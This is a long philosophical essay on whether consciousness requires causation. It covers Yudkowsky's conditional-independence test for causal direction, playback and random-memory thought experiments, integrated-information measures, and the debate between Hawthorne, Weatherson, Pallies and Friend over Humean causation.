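The two phases also mirror each other in how they respond to disturbances. Each is robust in the direction of rising entropy and fragile in the other direction, and in each the brain remembers the low-entropy side. An experimenter living in the backward phase, with memories and plans reversed like everyone else's there, would silence A and find that B stayed silent at what she called the next step.

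This suggests a way to accept half of Finney's argument. In 2005 he had proposed that causality exists only where there is an arrow of time, in regions far from equilibrium. He pointed out that in a gas at equilibrium, if A hits B and B then hits C, it is equally correct to say that C made B hit A. If causation does run in the direction in which entropy rises, the backward phase still contains causes, but they run the other way. A's pulse makes B fire, although an outside observer sees B fire first. The backward brain could then be conscious for the same reason as the forward one, and Finney would no longer have an example of consciousness without causation. Chalmers's conditions could also be met, if the "next" state means the next one in the brain's own order. A series of states picked independently at random would still fail, because its neurons don't depend on one another in either direction.

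Some people think instead that earlier events produce later ones whichever way entropy is changing, and that the symmetric equations leave out this fact about time. On this view, the backward phase lacks the right causes between neurons. If they also think consciousness requires those causes, they must say that the backward brain feels nothing. Finney's symmetry argument doesn't refute them, because it assumes that any difference relevant to consciousness would show up in the laws of physics. But their view has the awkward consequence that nobody could rule out being in the backward phase by being sure they were conscious, since a brain in that phase would be just as sure and would have the same kinds of memories as one in the forward phase.

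## Random bits in a memory, and causation defined by correlation

If causality is only correlation between states, as Egan holds, there must be a way to tell causes from other correlations. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in a 2008 essay. He wanted it to work even if time does not exist, because the physicist Julian Barbour had argued that reality consists of complete configurations of the universe, none of which really comes before another. According to Barbour, each momentary configuration of a brain carries an experience by itself. Yudkowsky doubted that a brain with every particle frozen in place could have experiences, and he preferred to tie experience to the causal relations between configurations. He offered this view as provisional.

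### Reading a direction from correlations

When someone throws rocks into a canyon, throws and crashes are correlated, and they would be correlated whichever one caused the other. People normally use the order in time to decide which is the cause. Yudkowsky used conditional independence instead. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other.

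In his example, two children, Alpha and Betty, may each throw a rock through his window when their parents are away. If he knows the parents are away, he learns nothing about Betty from finding out that Alpha threw a rock. But if he knows the window is broken, finding out that Alpha is innocent makes him suspect Betty. Knowing a common cause removes a correlation between its effects, while knowing a common effect creates one between its causes.

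Suppose there are three neighbouring snapshots, left, middle and right, each recording two variables, and each snapshot produces the two values in the next one separately. If causation runs from left to right, the middle values M₁ and M₂ should satisfy two conditions:

- P(M₂ | L₁, L₂) = P(M₂ | M₁, L₁, L₂)
- P(M₂ | R₁, R₂) ≠ P(M₂ | M₁, R₁, R₂)

In words, M₁ gives further information about M₂ to someone who knows the right snapshot, but not to someone who knows the left one. If the pattern is reversed, causation runs from right to left.

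In a later discussion of the essay, a reader reduced this to a numerical example. A₁ and B₁ are independent random bits. A₂ and B₂ each equal A₁ + B₁ plus their own independent noise term, which is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability. If A₁ is 1 and B₁ is 0, then A₂ and B₂ are each either 1 or 1.1, and learning one doesn't help to guess the other. In the opposite direction, if someone knows only that A₂ is 1.1 and B₂ is 1, then one of the original bits must have been 1 and the other 0, so learning A₁ reveals B₁.

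The table gives the mutual information in each pair, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

| Pair | Knowing nothing else | Knowing the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ and B₁ | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| A₂ and B₂ | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |

The figure of 0.5 is an average, since the original bits add up to 1 in half of all cases, and in those cases knowing one bit is enough to work out the other. Only A₂ and B₂ become independent once the other pair is known, so they must be the effects. The calculation does not use the order of events in time.

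### A memory full of random bits

Readers of the essay soon asked whether, if nothing in the universe really changes, a complete history of conscious beings stored all at once in a computer's memory might contain those beings as much as the universe does. One reply was that somebody would have to compute the history before storing it, and the computation would supply the causal relations. One objector then imagined filling the memory with random data, which would match such a history in a tiny fraction of cases. Because a memory's contents can also be read as one long number, the objector concluded that a large enough whole number would be full of conscious beings.

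The defender answered that random bits are independent, so they share no information and no bit has its value because of another. A million random bits should contain the 12-bit log of the two-neuron circuit about 240 times. Nobody would conclude from these matches that some bits copied others, because chance alone would produce about that many.

This correctly describes the process that filled the memory, but correlation is a property of a probability distribution, and a memory holds only one instance. Ebtekar (2021) makes a similar point about entropy in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*. Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, depends on the distribution and not on the state that occurs, so a high-entropy distribution can occasionally produce a very orderly state.

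Suppose two memories hold the same bits, but a simulation started from a random state wrote the first and coin tosses wrote the second. The bits in the first are correlated, unlike those in the second, because a different starting state would have produced different bits that still fitted together. If consciousness requires correlation, only the first memory can be conscious, although the two are now physically alike in every relevant way. Someone could accept this by saying that the experience happened while the simulation was running, but then neither memory is conscious afterwards, and the correlations in the first are only evidence of causes that operated elsewhere.

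The defender also has to say whose probabilities to use. The forum thread *Causation, Probability and Objectivity* points out that if probabilities describe what someone knows, and probabilities define causation, then causation is in the mind too, and an ideal reasoner could never be wrong about it. Someone who had read both memories would give every bit a probability of 0 or 1, so the correlations would disappear from the first memory as well.

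*The conscious tape* contains a similar dispute about a computer's complete written record. One participant was comfortable calling a tape conscious if it held the entire history of the machine's computation, but hesitated if it held only a result, such as a chess move. Another answered that a full log of a program is not the program, although a machine that replayed the log would reproduce the original consciousness. A third asked about a dormant machine with no inputs, whose state after N steps follows from its initial state and N, and whether increasing a counter would be enough to say that the machine is running. A fourth compared this to starting a stopwatch beside a comatose patient and declaring the patient well.

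Changing one symbol on a tape doesn't change the others, whether a computer or coin tosses produced them. Barbour's universe is just as static, so Yudkowsky needs something that it has and the tape lacks. The natural candidate is physical law, which relates neighbouring configurations of the universe but doesn't relate neighbouring symbols on a tape in the way the recorded program did. Statistical correlations can't be the difference, because a large collection of computed tapes would show the same correlations as the computations themselves.

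### When the test gives no answer or the wrong one

The reader who supplied the numerical example noted that it depends mostly on the assumption of separate production. Suppose A₂ and B₂ share the same noise term. They are then always equal, so someone who knows both original bits can still learn B₂ from A₂. Someone who knows A₂ and B₂ can also still predict B₁ better by learning A₁. Because there is a dependence in both directions, the test gives no answer.

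A hidden common cause can also make the test give a wrong answer. In another reader's example, a man spends all the money in two bank accounts on two windows of equal mass. Vandals break them, and the glass falls partly inside the house and partly outside. For someone who knows the bank balances but not the price of glass, the mass of one window reveals the mass of the other. Someone who has weighed both piles of glass already knows that each window's mass is half the total. According to the test, the broken glass caused the bank balances. Adding the price of glass to the first snapshot removes this error but still doesn't produce the right answer, because the masses then follow exactly from either snapshot.

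The same thing happens whenever the dynamics are deterministic and reversible. Suppose A always takes B's old value, and B becomes 1 if the two old values differed and 0 if they were the same. Each pair of values has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so M₁ adds no information about M₂ once the snapshot on either side is known. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his method doesn't work for such systems. This seriously limits a definition meant to apply to the whole universe, since the basic laws of physics may well be deterministic and reversible.

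He suggested that a broader kind of evidence might still reveal the direction. Suppose space explorers met English-speaking humans from a different Earth, too far away for a signal from any common source to have reached both Earths. The explorers would be astonished, even if light from both Earths could later reach the same place, because similarities need an explanation in what we call the past, but not in the future. Yudkowsky conceded that calling the meeting surprising brings probability back into the account.

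Many computer programs are deterministic but not reversible, and the test is easier to apply to these. Suppose a program sets both bits to 1 if both were 1, and otherwise sets both to 0. If both bits are now 0 and the first was 1 before, the second must have been 0. The test therefore gives the right direction if the program is started from many different states. But a single run from a single state again has no probabilities except 0 and 1.

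Different causal arrangements can also imply the same independences, even with only three variables. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) lists this as one of two basic limitations of statistical methods for finding causes. The other is that these methods need repeated samples.

| Arrangement | X and Z, with Y unknown | X and Z, with Y known |
|---|---|---|
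| X causes Y, which causes Z | Dependent | Independent |
| Z causes Y, which causes X | Dependent | Independent |
| Y causes both X and Z | Dependent | Independent |
| X and Z both cause Y | Independent | Dependent |

Statistical independences alone can identify only the last arrangement. The live two-neuron circuit has no such arrangement, because B has just one cause. If the sensor sends A a series of fair random bits, B copies A one step later. When the same record is read backwards, A copies B, and the two readings are statistically identical. Yudkowsky's test therefore can't identify the direction of causation in the circuit, even though A drives B at every step. A brain would provide more evidence for the test because its neurons combine many inputs, but the circuit shows that the test can miss an obvious case of causation.

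### Why Pearl starts from interventions

Yudkowsky appealed to Judea Pearl's view that causal arrows are more fundamental than the correlations they produce. But in *Bayesianism and Causality, or, Why I am Only a Half-Bayesian*, Pearl uses this view to argue that no one can derive causes from correlations alone. Someone who knew exactly how often diseases and symptoms occur together still couldn't work out from this that treating the symptoms wouldn't cure the disease. Pearl compares a probability distribution to an exact description of an object's shape, which is enough to work out how the object looks from any angle but not how it would deform if squeezed.

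In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, Heitmann (2024) illustrates the problem with a table of drug data from a textbook by Pearl and others. The table shows how many patients recovered.

| Blood pressure | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| High | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

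The drug seems to help patients overall but harm those in each group. If high blood pressure makes patients less likely to take the drug, the figures for the separate groups are the right ones to compare, and the drug is harmful. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, the totals are the right ones to compare, and the drug is beneficial. The numbers are the same in both cases, but only one answer can be right about what would happen if doctors gave everyone the drug.

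Pearl thinks observation can still help test causal assumptions. His model in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no other links, contains seven separate causal assumptions. Observation can't test any of them alone, but together they imply that X and Z are independent given Y. If observation shows that they aren't, at least one assumption is wrong. Pearl also quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that every causal conclusion needs some causal premise.

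*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) also treats statistical structure as a by-product of physical mechanisms. This fits Yudkowsky's preference for causal arrows, but it makes his test a way to discover causation rather than define it. A participant in *Causation, Probability and Objectivity* similarly said that causality is about responses to hypothetical interventions, and that probability only models uncertainty about them.

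### One shared bit and no influence

A playback is the simplest case in which the distinction between correlation and causation matters for consciousness. Suppose the recordings come from a circuit whose sensor sent fair random bits. A's present value and B's next value then share one bit of information in both the playback and the live circuit. If an experimenter instead sets A by tossing a coin, the two values still share one bit in the live circuit but none in the playback.

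Random errors can sometimes reveal what causes what without an experimenter having to intervene. If A misfires in one step out of ten, B copies those mistakes in the live circuit. In the playback, B follows its own recording, so it disagrees with A a tenth of the time. Janzing and Schölkopf note that methods for finding causes often benefit from such randomness. If consciousness depended on correlations among neurons, a perfect playback would have whatever experience the original had.

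Integrated information can also be measured by either observing a system or intervening on it. An earlier version of the theory used a measure that *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) calls Φ_DM. It treats every possible past state of a system as equally likely, then calculates how much the present state of the whole reveals about the past beyond what the parts reveal separately. Φ_DM is hard to apply to biological recordings, so Barrett and Seth introduced Φ_E, which uses the distribution of states the system actually goes through.

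They say that Φ_DM reflects what a system could do, while Φ_E reflects what it has done. Φ_DM treats consciousness partly as a capacity, whereas Φ_E fits William James's idea that consciousness is a process. They add that the distinction fades for systems that visit all their states in fixed proportions over a long run.

For example, suppose each of two neurons copies the other's previous value, but on average takes the opposite value in one step out of ten. A neuron's own past then gives no information about its present, but the pair's past gives about 1.06 bits of information about the pair's present. Over a long run, all four combinations of values are equally common, so Φ_E and the average of Φ_DM are the same. The table compares this pair with a playback of many recordings of it.

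| How the past states and transitions are found | Live pair | Playback |
|---|---|---|
| From observed data only (Φ_E) | 1.06 bits | 1.06 bits |
| By assuming equally likely past states and estimating the transitions from data (Φ_DM) | 1.06 bits | 1.06 bits |
| By having an experimenter set the past states at random | 1.06 bits | 0 bits |

For the second row, Barrett and Seth explain that researchers can calculate Φ_DM without disturbing the system, by estimating from data how often each state follows each other state. The calculation treats all past states as equally likely, but researchers don't put the system into those states. If the data come from a playback, the estimated transitions describe the recordings and don't show how the neurons would respond if someone changed their states. Only the third method, which Marshall and colleagues describe for the current theory, detects that the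 neurons have no effect on each other.

The observational measures may still be useful for a hospital patient, because nobody is replaying the patient's brain activity. But these measures don't all track the same thing. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six candidate measures on simulated eight-node networks and found that no two agreed consistently.

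### Information in a single object

One way to repair the correlation-only account is to use a measure of shared information that applies to single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(*x* : *y*) = K(*x*) + K(*y*) − K(*x*, *y*)

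Janzing and Schölkopf argue that if two objects share significantly more than zero bits, one influenced the other or something influenced both. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) gives the example of two companies selling T-shirts with the same complex pattern. Nobody would believe the designers came up with it independently, even though there is only one pattern to compare.

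We can't reach this conclusion from a single pair of strings using ordinary statistics. If every pair of digits is a separate sample, two long identical strings are strong evidence of dependence. But if each whole string is one sample, both might come from sources that always produce that same string. The outputs would then be statistically independent, because neither ever varies. Janzing and Schölkopf would still infer a causal link, for instance that one engineer designed both sources.

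For a thousand steps of the two-neuron circuit with a random sensor, each neuron's record takes about 1,000 bits to describe. Describing both together also takes about 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to copy, so the records share about 1,000 bits. Measuring shared information this way solves the problem of the single instance, but it undermines the reply about random memories, because the same two records would still share about 1,000 bits if coin tosses happened to produce them.

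The chance of such a match is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so anyone who found the memory would be justified in inferring that something had copied one record from the other. The principle is an excellent rule of inference, but the thought experiment stipulates that the inference is wrong in this case. If causation is defined as shared algorithmic information, however, the inference can't be wrong, and the randomly filled memory contains the same causal relations as the computed one. Someone who accepts that definition and thinks the right causal relations are enough for consciousness would have to say that random bits can be conscious.

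The definition also misses real causes. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who must each write down a thousand binary digits and who both write the digits of π. The match is weak evidence of contact between them, because a short program can produce those digits. Similarly, if the sensor makes A fire on every second step, A still drives B, but their records are so simple that they can share almost no information.

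How much shared information counts also depends on what one already knows. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal because both are human, so the similarity suggests a closer relationship only if it exceeds what people generally have in common. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that causality is relative to background information. That is reasonable for a biologist choosing a question, but awkward if whether someone is in pain depends on what causes what.

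Determining the direction of causation requires another assumption. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that the algorithmic version of conditional independence still can't distinguish between causal arrangements with the same independences. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore also assume that the mechanisms in a causal system share no information with one another. Suppose a switch has two positions, and each gives a bell-shaped distribution of readings with a different centre. If the switch causes the readings, the description consists of how often the switch is in each position and how it shifts the curve, and these two facts are unrelated. If the readings cause the switch's position, the rule for inferring the position from a reading has to match the centres and widths of the two curves, which would be an unexplained coincidence. But when B copies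 fair random bits from A, neither direction involves a coincidence, so the circuit still has no direction.

### A direction from an orderly beginning

Another repair derives the direction of causation from the low entropy of the early universe. Yudkowsky knew of this approach but thought causal arrows might be more fundamental than entropy. He argued that a computer can calculate a history one local step at a time if it begins in an ordered state, but to find one that ends in an ordered state, the computer would have to generate a vast number of histories and discard nearly all of them. A reader pointed out that one could calculate an ordinary history and then reverse the frames. Another noted that the computer would be running in a universe where entropy increases, which may be why the first kind of history is easier to calculate.

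*Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2024) describes a model in which reversible, deterministic rules produce a causal direction. Each system has a visible state and an endless string of hidden digits. The digits start out random and independent, and each event uses a new one, like a new roll of a die. To an observer who sees only the visible states, the systems seem to follow probabilistic rules with a definite causal structure.

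In the simplest example, a walker starts at 0 and moves by −1, 0 or +1. A separate memory records the walker's position, and the walker then takes another step.

| Time | Walker | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 0 | Empty |
| 1 | Takes a random step | Empty |
| 2 | Stays still | Records the walker's position |
| 3 | Takes another random step | Keeps the record |

When the model runs backwards, the walker always returns to the position recorded in the memory, although the two don't interact during that step, and then always returns to 0. Fresh random steps would do both only one time in nine. When the model runs forwards, the probabilities for each event depend only on how that event works, but in reverse they also depend on events elsewhere in the model. If the hidden digits are instead independent of the visible states at the end, the direction of causation reverses, much as it may in Finney's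 backward phase.

This removes Yudkowsky's problem with reversible laws, because the test can work on the visible states even though the full dynamics are reversible. Ebtekar and Hutter caution that their toy model doesn't settle how time's arrows arise in the real universe. *Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* also warns that preferring to specify initial rather than final conditions already introduces a direction of time. In Ebtekar and Hutter's model, causation points away from whatever moment has the special condition, which leaves open why our universe had such a moment.

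Even then, Ebtekar and Hutter say that the arrows for their entire model universe describe only probabilities, not the effects of interventions, because an intervention would change the dynamics and nothing exists outside the universe to do so. Interventions make sense for parts of the universe. For example, one system can act as an experimenter who sets the state of another, and many copies of the second system can exist in different surroundings. They also point out that if every variable has a fixed value, a purely probabilistic model fits any set of arrows. A causal model still contains information in that case because it specifies what would change after an intervention, which is the information needed for a single run of a simulated brain.

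Heitmann tries to obtain that information from physics. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer assign probabilities to events throughout history by combining the basic laws with a low-entropy beginning and a uniform probability distribution over the microscopic states compatible with it. Heitmann uses these probabilities to work out what would probably have happened under different conditions, and from the results reconstructs a causal graph whose arrows point towards later times. Heitmann acknowledges James Woodward's worry that choosing which counterfactuals to consider may require already knowing some of the causal structure. If so, the method explains why causes precede their effects but doesn't show that causation is nothing but probability.

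The approach provides probabilities that don't depend on what anyone knows, which the reply about random memories lacked. Physics implies that the bits produced by coin tosses are independent and that those produced by the simulation are correlated. The drawback is that the difference between the two memories depends on a distribution over possible histories of the entire universe. For a Humean such as Lewis, who treats laws and probabilities as summaries of everything that happens, the causal relations inside one brain would then depend partly on events far outside it.

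## An exact duplicate of a brain in a world with different regularities

Humeans try to ground every causal fact in what David Lewis called "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact" (quoted in Loewer 1996, *Humean Supervenience*). The mosaic consists of qualities at points in space and time, and nothing at one point forces anything at another. Lewis's theory handles the playback correctly, unlike the simple regularity account, but it still makes the causal relations inside a brain depend on the rest of the world. John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that this dependence is enough to refute the theory.

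### From laws to causes

Lewis started with laws, which he defined as the generalisations in the true summary of the mosaic that best balances simplicity and information. A balance is needed because a complete list of events would be far too long, and a statement as short as "something happens" gives almost no information.

Suppose a world contains a million live two-neuron circuits, each with a random sensor, and each runs for a thousand steps. A full list of the neurons' values takes two billion bits. With the rule "B copies A one step later", the list can omit nearly all of B's values, which cuts it almost in half. The rule is therefore a good candidate for a law. Lewis gave no formula for balancing simplicity and strength, so counting bits is only a convenient stand-in.

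In a world of playbacks, B's values would match A's just as well. But more general laws about electricity would already cover both the devices and the neurons, and under those laws B would follow its own row of the recording whatever A did.

Laws then determine what would have happened in other circumstances. In Lewis's alternative world, A is silent at step 4. Our laws are violated there just enough to silence A, and they hold afterwards. In the live circuit, those laws keep B silent too, which is why B's firing depends on A's.

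A system's simplicity depends on its vocabulary, so Lewis required the competing systems to use words for natural properties, such as mass and charge. Otherwise someone could make any pattern a law by inventing a word for it.

A Humean can therefore reject contrived mappings without believing in anything beyond patterns. Putnam's rock goes from state *a* to state *b*, but no simple law relates those groups of states. The rock's molecules affect one another as in any other object, but being in *a* does not cause the rock to be in *b*.

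The random memory fails too, because no law makes one of its bits depend on another. The wristwatch is harder to exclude, because its steady ticking follows from simple laws. To exclude it, a Humean has to rely on Chalmers's requirement of separate parts, as everyone else does.

### Hawthorne's argument

On the simple regularity account, a bonfire in a garden causes smoke only if smoke accompanies every bonfire. Pallies (2019) uses this example in *Why Humean Causation is Extrinsic* to show how causation can depend on distant events, since one smokeless bonfire on another planet would mean that the one in the garden didn't cause its smoke. Lewis's theory is less sensitive to single exceptions, but its laws still summarise the whole world.

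A region has a feature intrinsically if every possible duplicate of the region has it too, and extrinsically if some duplicate lacks it. Hawthorne (2004), in *Why Humeans are out of their minds*, argued from two premises:

- Any duplicate of a region that wholly contains Hawthorne contains someone with his conscious life.
- His conscious life has causal requirements.

If causation depends on the rest of the world, some duplicates of the region should exist in worlds whose laws don't support the causal relations in his brain. According to the second premise, nobody in those duplicates has his conscious life, but the first premise implies that someone does. Hawthorne concluded that Humeanism is false.

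He thought the first premise was obvious, because if he is in pain, a region where nobody is in pain can't be a duplicate of the region he occupies. Friend (2021) goes through his reasons for the second premise in *Why I'm not a Humean*. Paying attention to something, even a headache, seems to involve being affected by it. A being that existed for only an instant wouldn't last long enough to be conscious, and a series of such beings wouldn't be conscious either unless each one caused the next. Experiences of colour also seem to include a tendency to make people judge some colours more alike than others.

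Lewis had already accepted this consequence in 1994, when he wrote that if causation rests on laws, the causal roles of his brain states are not entirely local. He added, "That's an unpleasant surprise, but I'm prepared to bite the bullet." He also had a reason to doubt the first premise, since he held that what a state feels like depends on the role such states play in a suitable population. Fred Dretske held that what a state feels like depends on evolutionary history.

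### Uncles and local laws

In *Humeans Aren't Out of Their Minds*, Weatherson (2007) replied that Hawthorne's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. A feature can be extrinsic in general and still be present in every duplicate of a particular region. For example, whether a house contains an uncle depends on more than the house. Weatherson's house contained no uncles when he was writing, but a duplicate of it would contain one in a world where his brothers had children. But any duplicate of the whole Earth, from its formation to its destruction, contains duplicates of Weatherson, his parents and his parents' brothers, so it must contain uncles.

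Causation could work in the same way if a region contained enough of the relevant pattern. Weatherson illustrates this with a deliberately implausible theory, on which one event causes another if every event of the first type within 50 miles is followed by an event of the second type. On this theory, the events in Ford's Theatre alone don't determine whether John Wilkes Booth's shot caused Abraham Lincoln's death, because the results of other shots in Washington matter too. The events in a sphere extending 50 miles from the theatre do determine it, as do the events in any duplicate of that sphere.

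Lewis's theory can give the same result if it allows local laws. Suppose a world has two large regions, one that follows our laws and one that follows different laws. Weatherson thinks it would be foolish to say that nothing causes anything in either region. The best summary of that world would give each region its own laws.

Weatherson argues that a single human body could also have its own laws. Our laws neatly summarise the movements of its billions of billions of particles, and its boundary is sharp enough to pick it out naturally. The statement "in this body, our laws hold" would therefore be informative and fairly simple even if very different regularities held everywhere else. He requires that the description of the region not be "too gruesome", meaning too artificial.

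Weatherson also questions the first premise. In his example, Tweedledee looks at a perfectly symmetrical landscape, with one bird singing behind each ear, and has an overwhelming feeling of symmetry. Tweedledum contains an exact duplicate of Tweedledee, plus some extra sensors and brain cells that let him feel magnetic fields. A magnetic disturbance to his left gives him a jarring sensation on that side, so he doesn't share the feeling of symmetry. Weatherson calls such feelings "totality qualia", because having them depends partly on having no others. Similarly, a symmetrical picture stops being symmetrical if someone adds a strip to one side.

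The part of Tweedledum that duplicates Tweedledee includes whatever controls his speech, and it does exactly what it does in Tweedledee. The odd result is that Tweedledum would describe the scene as perfectly symmetrical while feeling that it wasn't, much like Joe in Chalmers's replacement argument. The example also concerns only one feeling, so it gives no reason to think that a duplicate of a conscious person might feel nothing at all.

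### Larger patterns that defeat local ones

The reply about local laws has to work in every world that contains a duplicate of the person. Pallies first considers a world containing only a duplicate of the region his body occupies. Particles constantly enter and leave his actual body. In the duplicate, they appear from nowhere at the edge or vanish there, so mass and energy aren't conserved. Since our laws are false in that region, they can't be its local laws. Weatherson might reply that a narrower rule about nerve cells could still hold deeper inside, and that a mind may need only such a rule.

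Two other worlds are harder for him to deal with. In Malebranchean World, billions of very different planets surround an Author who writes stories in a notebook, and everything she writes happens on one of the planets a second later. One planet is a duplicate of Earth. The simplest informative summary of this world is that whatever the Author writes comes true, which is far shorter than a list of separate laws for every planet. If a bonfire on the duplicate Earth hadn't been there, its smoke would still have appeared, because the Author would still have written about the smoke, so on Lewis's theory the fire didn't cause it.

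Plenitude World contains every possible pattern of the basic physical properties and relations. A small version with two neurons, A and B, shows why local laws fail there. If each neuron either fires or doesn't at each of six steps, there are 4,096 possible logs of their activity. Suppose the world consists of 4,096 separate pairs, one for each log. B copies A throughout in 128 of the pairs, but across all of them, B fires only half the time after A fires. The sentence "every possible log occurs once" describes this world very efficiently. Adding the law "in this pair, B copies A" would save only five bits, but just identifying the pair would take 12.

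In the full Plenitude World, smoke without fire would break no law, and a world that lost only the fire would be more like the original than one that lost the smoke too. If the fire were removed, the smoke would therefore remain, so the fire doesn't cause it. Pallies concludes that duplicates of human bodies in such a world also lack the causal relations our bodies have, and that Humeans must treat all causal facts about a region as extrinsic to it.

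Lewis's limits on what is possible would rule out Plenitude World. Pallies replies that a smaller version, containing every pattern of up to some large number of objects, would be enough. Friend adds that Humeans generally hold that anything can exist alongside anything else, so they would have difficulty excluding every world of this kind.

Plenitude World is more damaging to Humeanism than the Author's planets are. A brain on one of those planets is much like a brain in a replay, since something outside it determines each firing in advance. Anyone who already denies that a replayed brain is conscious could also deny that this one is. But nothing outside the brain in Plenitude World determines its firings. According to Lewis's theory, it lacks causes only because so many other things exist.

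Pallies also mentions overriding causes, in a note that his main argument doesn't rely on. In a standard example, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who obey the higher rank. The major's order causes the advance, although the sergeant's would have caused it if the major had been silent. If the major is standing outside a region, a duplicate of that region in a world with the same laws but no major contains the same events, but there the sergeant's order causes the advance. Friend uses such cases as a second argument against Weatherson. Other philosophers deny that one order overrides the other, and some say that both are causes.

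### A weaker premise and a stronger one

Friend thinks Hawthorne can't rely on intuition alone for his first premise, because too many theories reject it. These include Lewis's, Dretske's, and the view that seeing a tree partly consists in a relation to the actual tree. On that view, a duplicate brain that was hallucinating a tree would have a different experience. But none of these theories implies that the duplicate would have no experience at all.

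Friend therefore requires only that duplicates of some region containing him, however large, contain someone with a conscious life of some kind. Even this is incompatible with Humeanism if consciousness needs causes. No region is large enough to guarantee our causal relations, because even a duplicate of our whole universe could be a tiny part of Plenitude World, where it would lack them. Friend calls features that no region can guarantee "maximally extrinsic". In *Humeans are out of this World* (2021), Shumener similarly objects that Humeans make the laws of nature extrinsic to the whole universe.

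Friend argues that consciousness can't be maximally extrinsic, meaning dependent on everything that exists. Humeans can defend their view of causation by pointing out that a region where one event causes another looks the same as one where the same events happen in the same order by chance. This makes sense if the difference lies outside the region. But people can tell from their own point of view that they are conscious. If consciousness were maximally extrinsic, Friend says, noticing it would put a person in contact with the entire world.

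A Humean could answer that people can know they are conscious without knowing what consciousness depends on, just as they could recognise water before they knew what it was made of. It is still strange that someone who was sure of Humeanism and of the causal requirement could infer from a headache that our universe isn't a tiny part of Plenitude World. Philosophers who think that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings face a similar puzzle, because it then seems that people can learn facts about those surroundings by introspection, but many of these philosophers keep the view anyway.

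Friend has weakened the first premise, so he has to strengthen the second to claim that causal relations are necessary both for him to be conscious and for any duplicate of him to be. He doesn't expect Hawthorne's reasons to persuade Humeans, who usually think of a person as a series of momentary states. Requiring causal links between those states would assume what Hawthorne needs to prove.

Friend instead imagines two conscious people, here called Anna and Beth, whose brains are identical and go through the same states for a while. Each brain has a front part and a back part, neither of which is enough for consciousness alone. Anna's front part and Beth's back part together go through the full pattern of a conscious brain, as do Beth's front part and Anna's back part. Friend assumes that neither combination is conscious.

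He doesn't think distance can be the basic reason, because a brain stays conscious if slightly squashed or stretched. The combinations lack the right signals between their parts. Suppose a surgeon used fast optical fibres to connect Anna's front part to Beth's back part exactly as those parts connect in a normal brain. We would be less willing to deny that this combination was conscious, and less sure that Anna and Beth still were.

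Someone who thinks the pattern is enough could accept that the scattered combinations are conscious. If each brain had ten parts instead of two, there would be 1,024 ways to take each part from one woman or the other, so the two brains would contain 1,024 overlapping minds. Because the minds would all have the same experience, a defender might count them as one mind that exists many times over. That is no more absurd than other consequences of the pattern view, but few people would accept it unless they already held the view.

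Friend also cites a 2016 neuroscience study by Fischer and colleagues, which linked coma to injuries in a small area of the brainstem. That area normally has functional connections to two regions of the cortex, which become disconnected in disorders of consciousness. These findings show that connections matter in living brains. But the injuries presumably also change which neurons fire, so, unlike a replay, they don't separate the effects of causation from those of the firing pattern.

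Lewis could agree with Friend about Anna and Beth. Silencing Anna's front part wouldn't affect Beth's back part, so the scattered combination fails Lewis's test too. The case supports the claim that consciousness needs causes, but it is a problem for Humeans only when combined with the first premise.

Friend accepts that his argument doesn't refute "singularist" Humeans. They deny that any event necessitates another, but they think that whether one event causes another doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. C. J. Ducasse, for example, held in 1926 that the cause of a change is the only other change in its immediate surroundings just before it. Friend notes that few people defend this kind of Humeanism.

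### When does a lucky pattern contain causes?

If neurons match by luck and no signals pass between them, Lewis's theory normally implies that they don't cause one another to fire. It implies the opposite for a perfect imitation of a brain. Suppose that, in a universe where our laws hold everywhere else, every molecule in some region happens to move exactly as the molecules in a living brain would. Someone who believes in necessary connections could say that the region only appears to contain causation. Lewis can't, because he thinks laws are summaries of what happens, and everything in the region fits them. Its neurons therefore cause one another to fire, as in any other brain. If the laws are deterministic, no further fact could make the region's behavior a matter of luck.

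The table shows when neurons cause one another to fire according to three views of causation.

| View of causation | Only the firing matches a living brain | Every molecule matches, and our laws hold elsewhere | Every molecule matches, in Plenitude World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws summarise the whole world (Lewis) | No | Yes | No |
| Causation is local but consists only of qualities | Depends on what lies between the neurons | Yes | Yes |
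| Causation is a further tie between events | No | Only if the tie is present | Only if the tie is present |

Weatherson's local laws could change the first entry in the first row. For the unconnected neurons, the law "in this pair, B copies A" saves one bit for each step at which they match, because B's value doesn't have to be listed separately. But the law must also identify the pair, which uses up the saving if the match is no longer than we would expect by chance in a universe of that size. On average, one pair in 32 will match through five transitions, and identifying one pair in 32 takes five bits, so the law saves nothing. A match lasting 1,000 transitions would save 1,000 bits, but we would expect to find one only among about 10³⁰¹ pairs, and identifying it would also take 1,000 bits.

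A much luckier match might qualify. Suppose a universe contains only a million such pairs, so identifying one takes about 20 bits, and stating the rule takes another 30. A match of more than 50 steps would then justify its own law, unless Weatherson's condition about artificial descriptions excluded it. Under that law, A would count as causing B's firing even though no signal passed between them.

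This would also make present causation depend on future luck. If the neurons have matched for 40 steps, at least ten more matches are needed to justify including the law, and the chance of getting them is 1 in 1,024. Whether A has been causing B to fire would depend on those ten steps. If consciousness required causes, and a brain's neurons matched by luck in this way, then whether the brain was conscious now could depend on what happened to it later.

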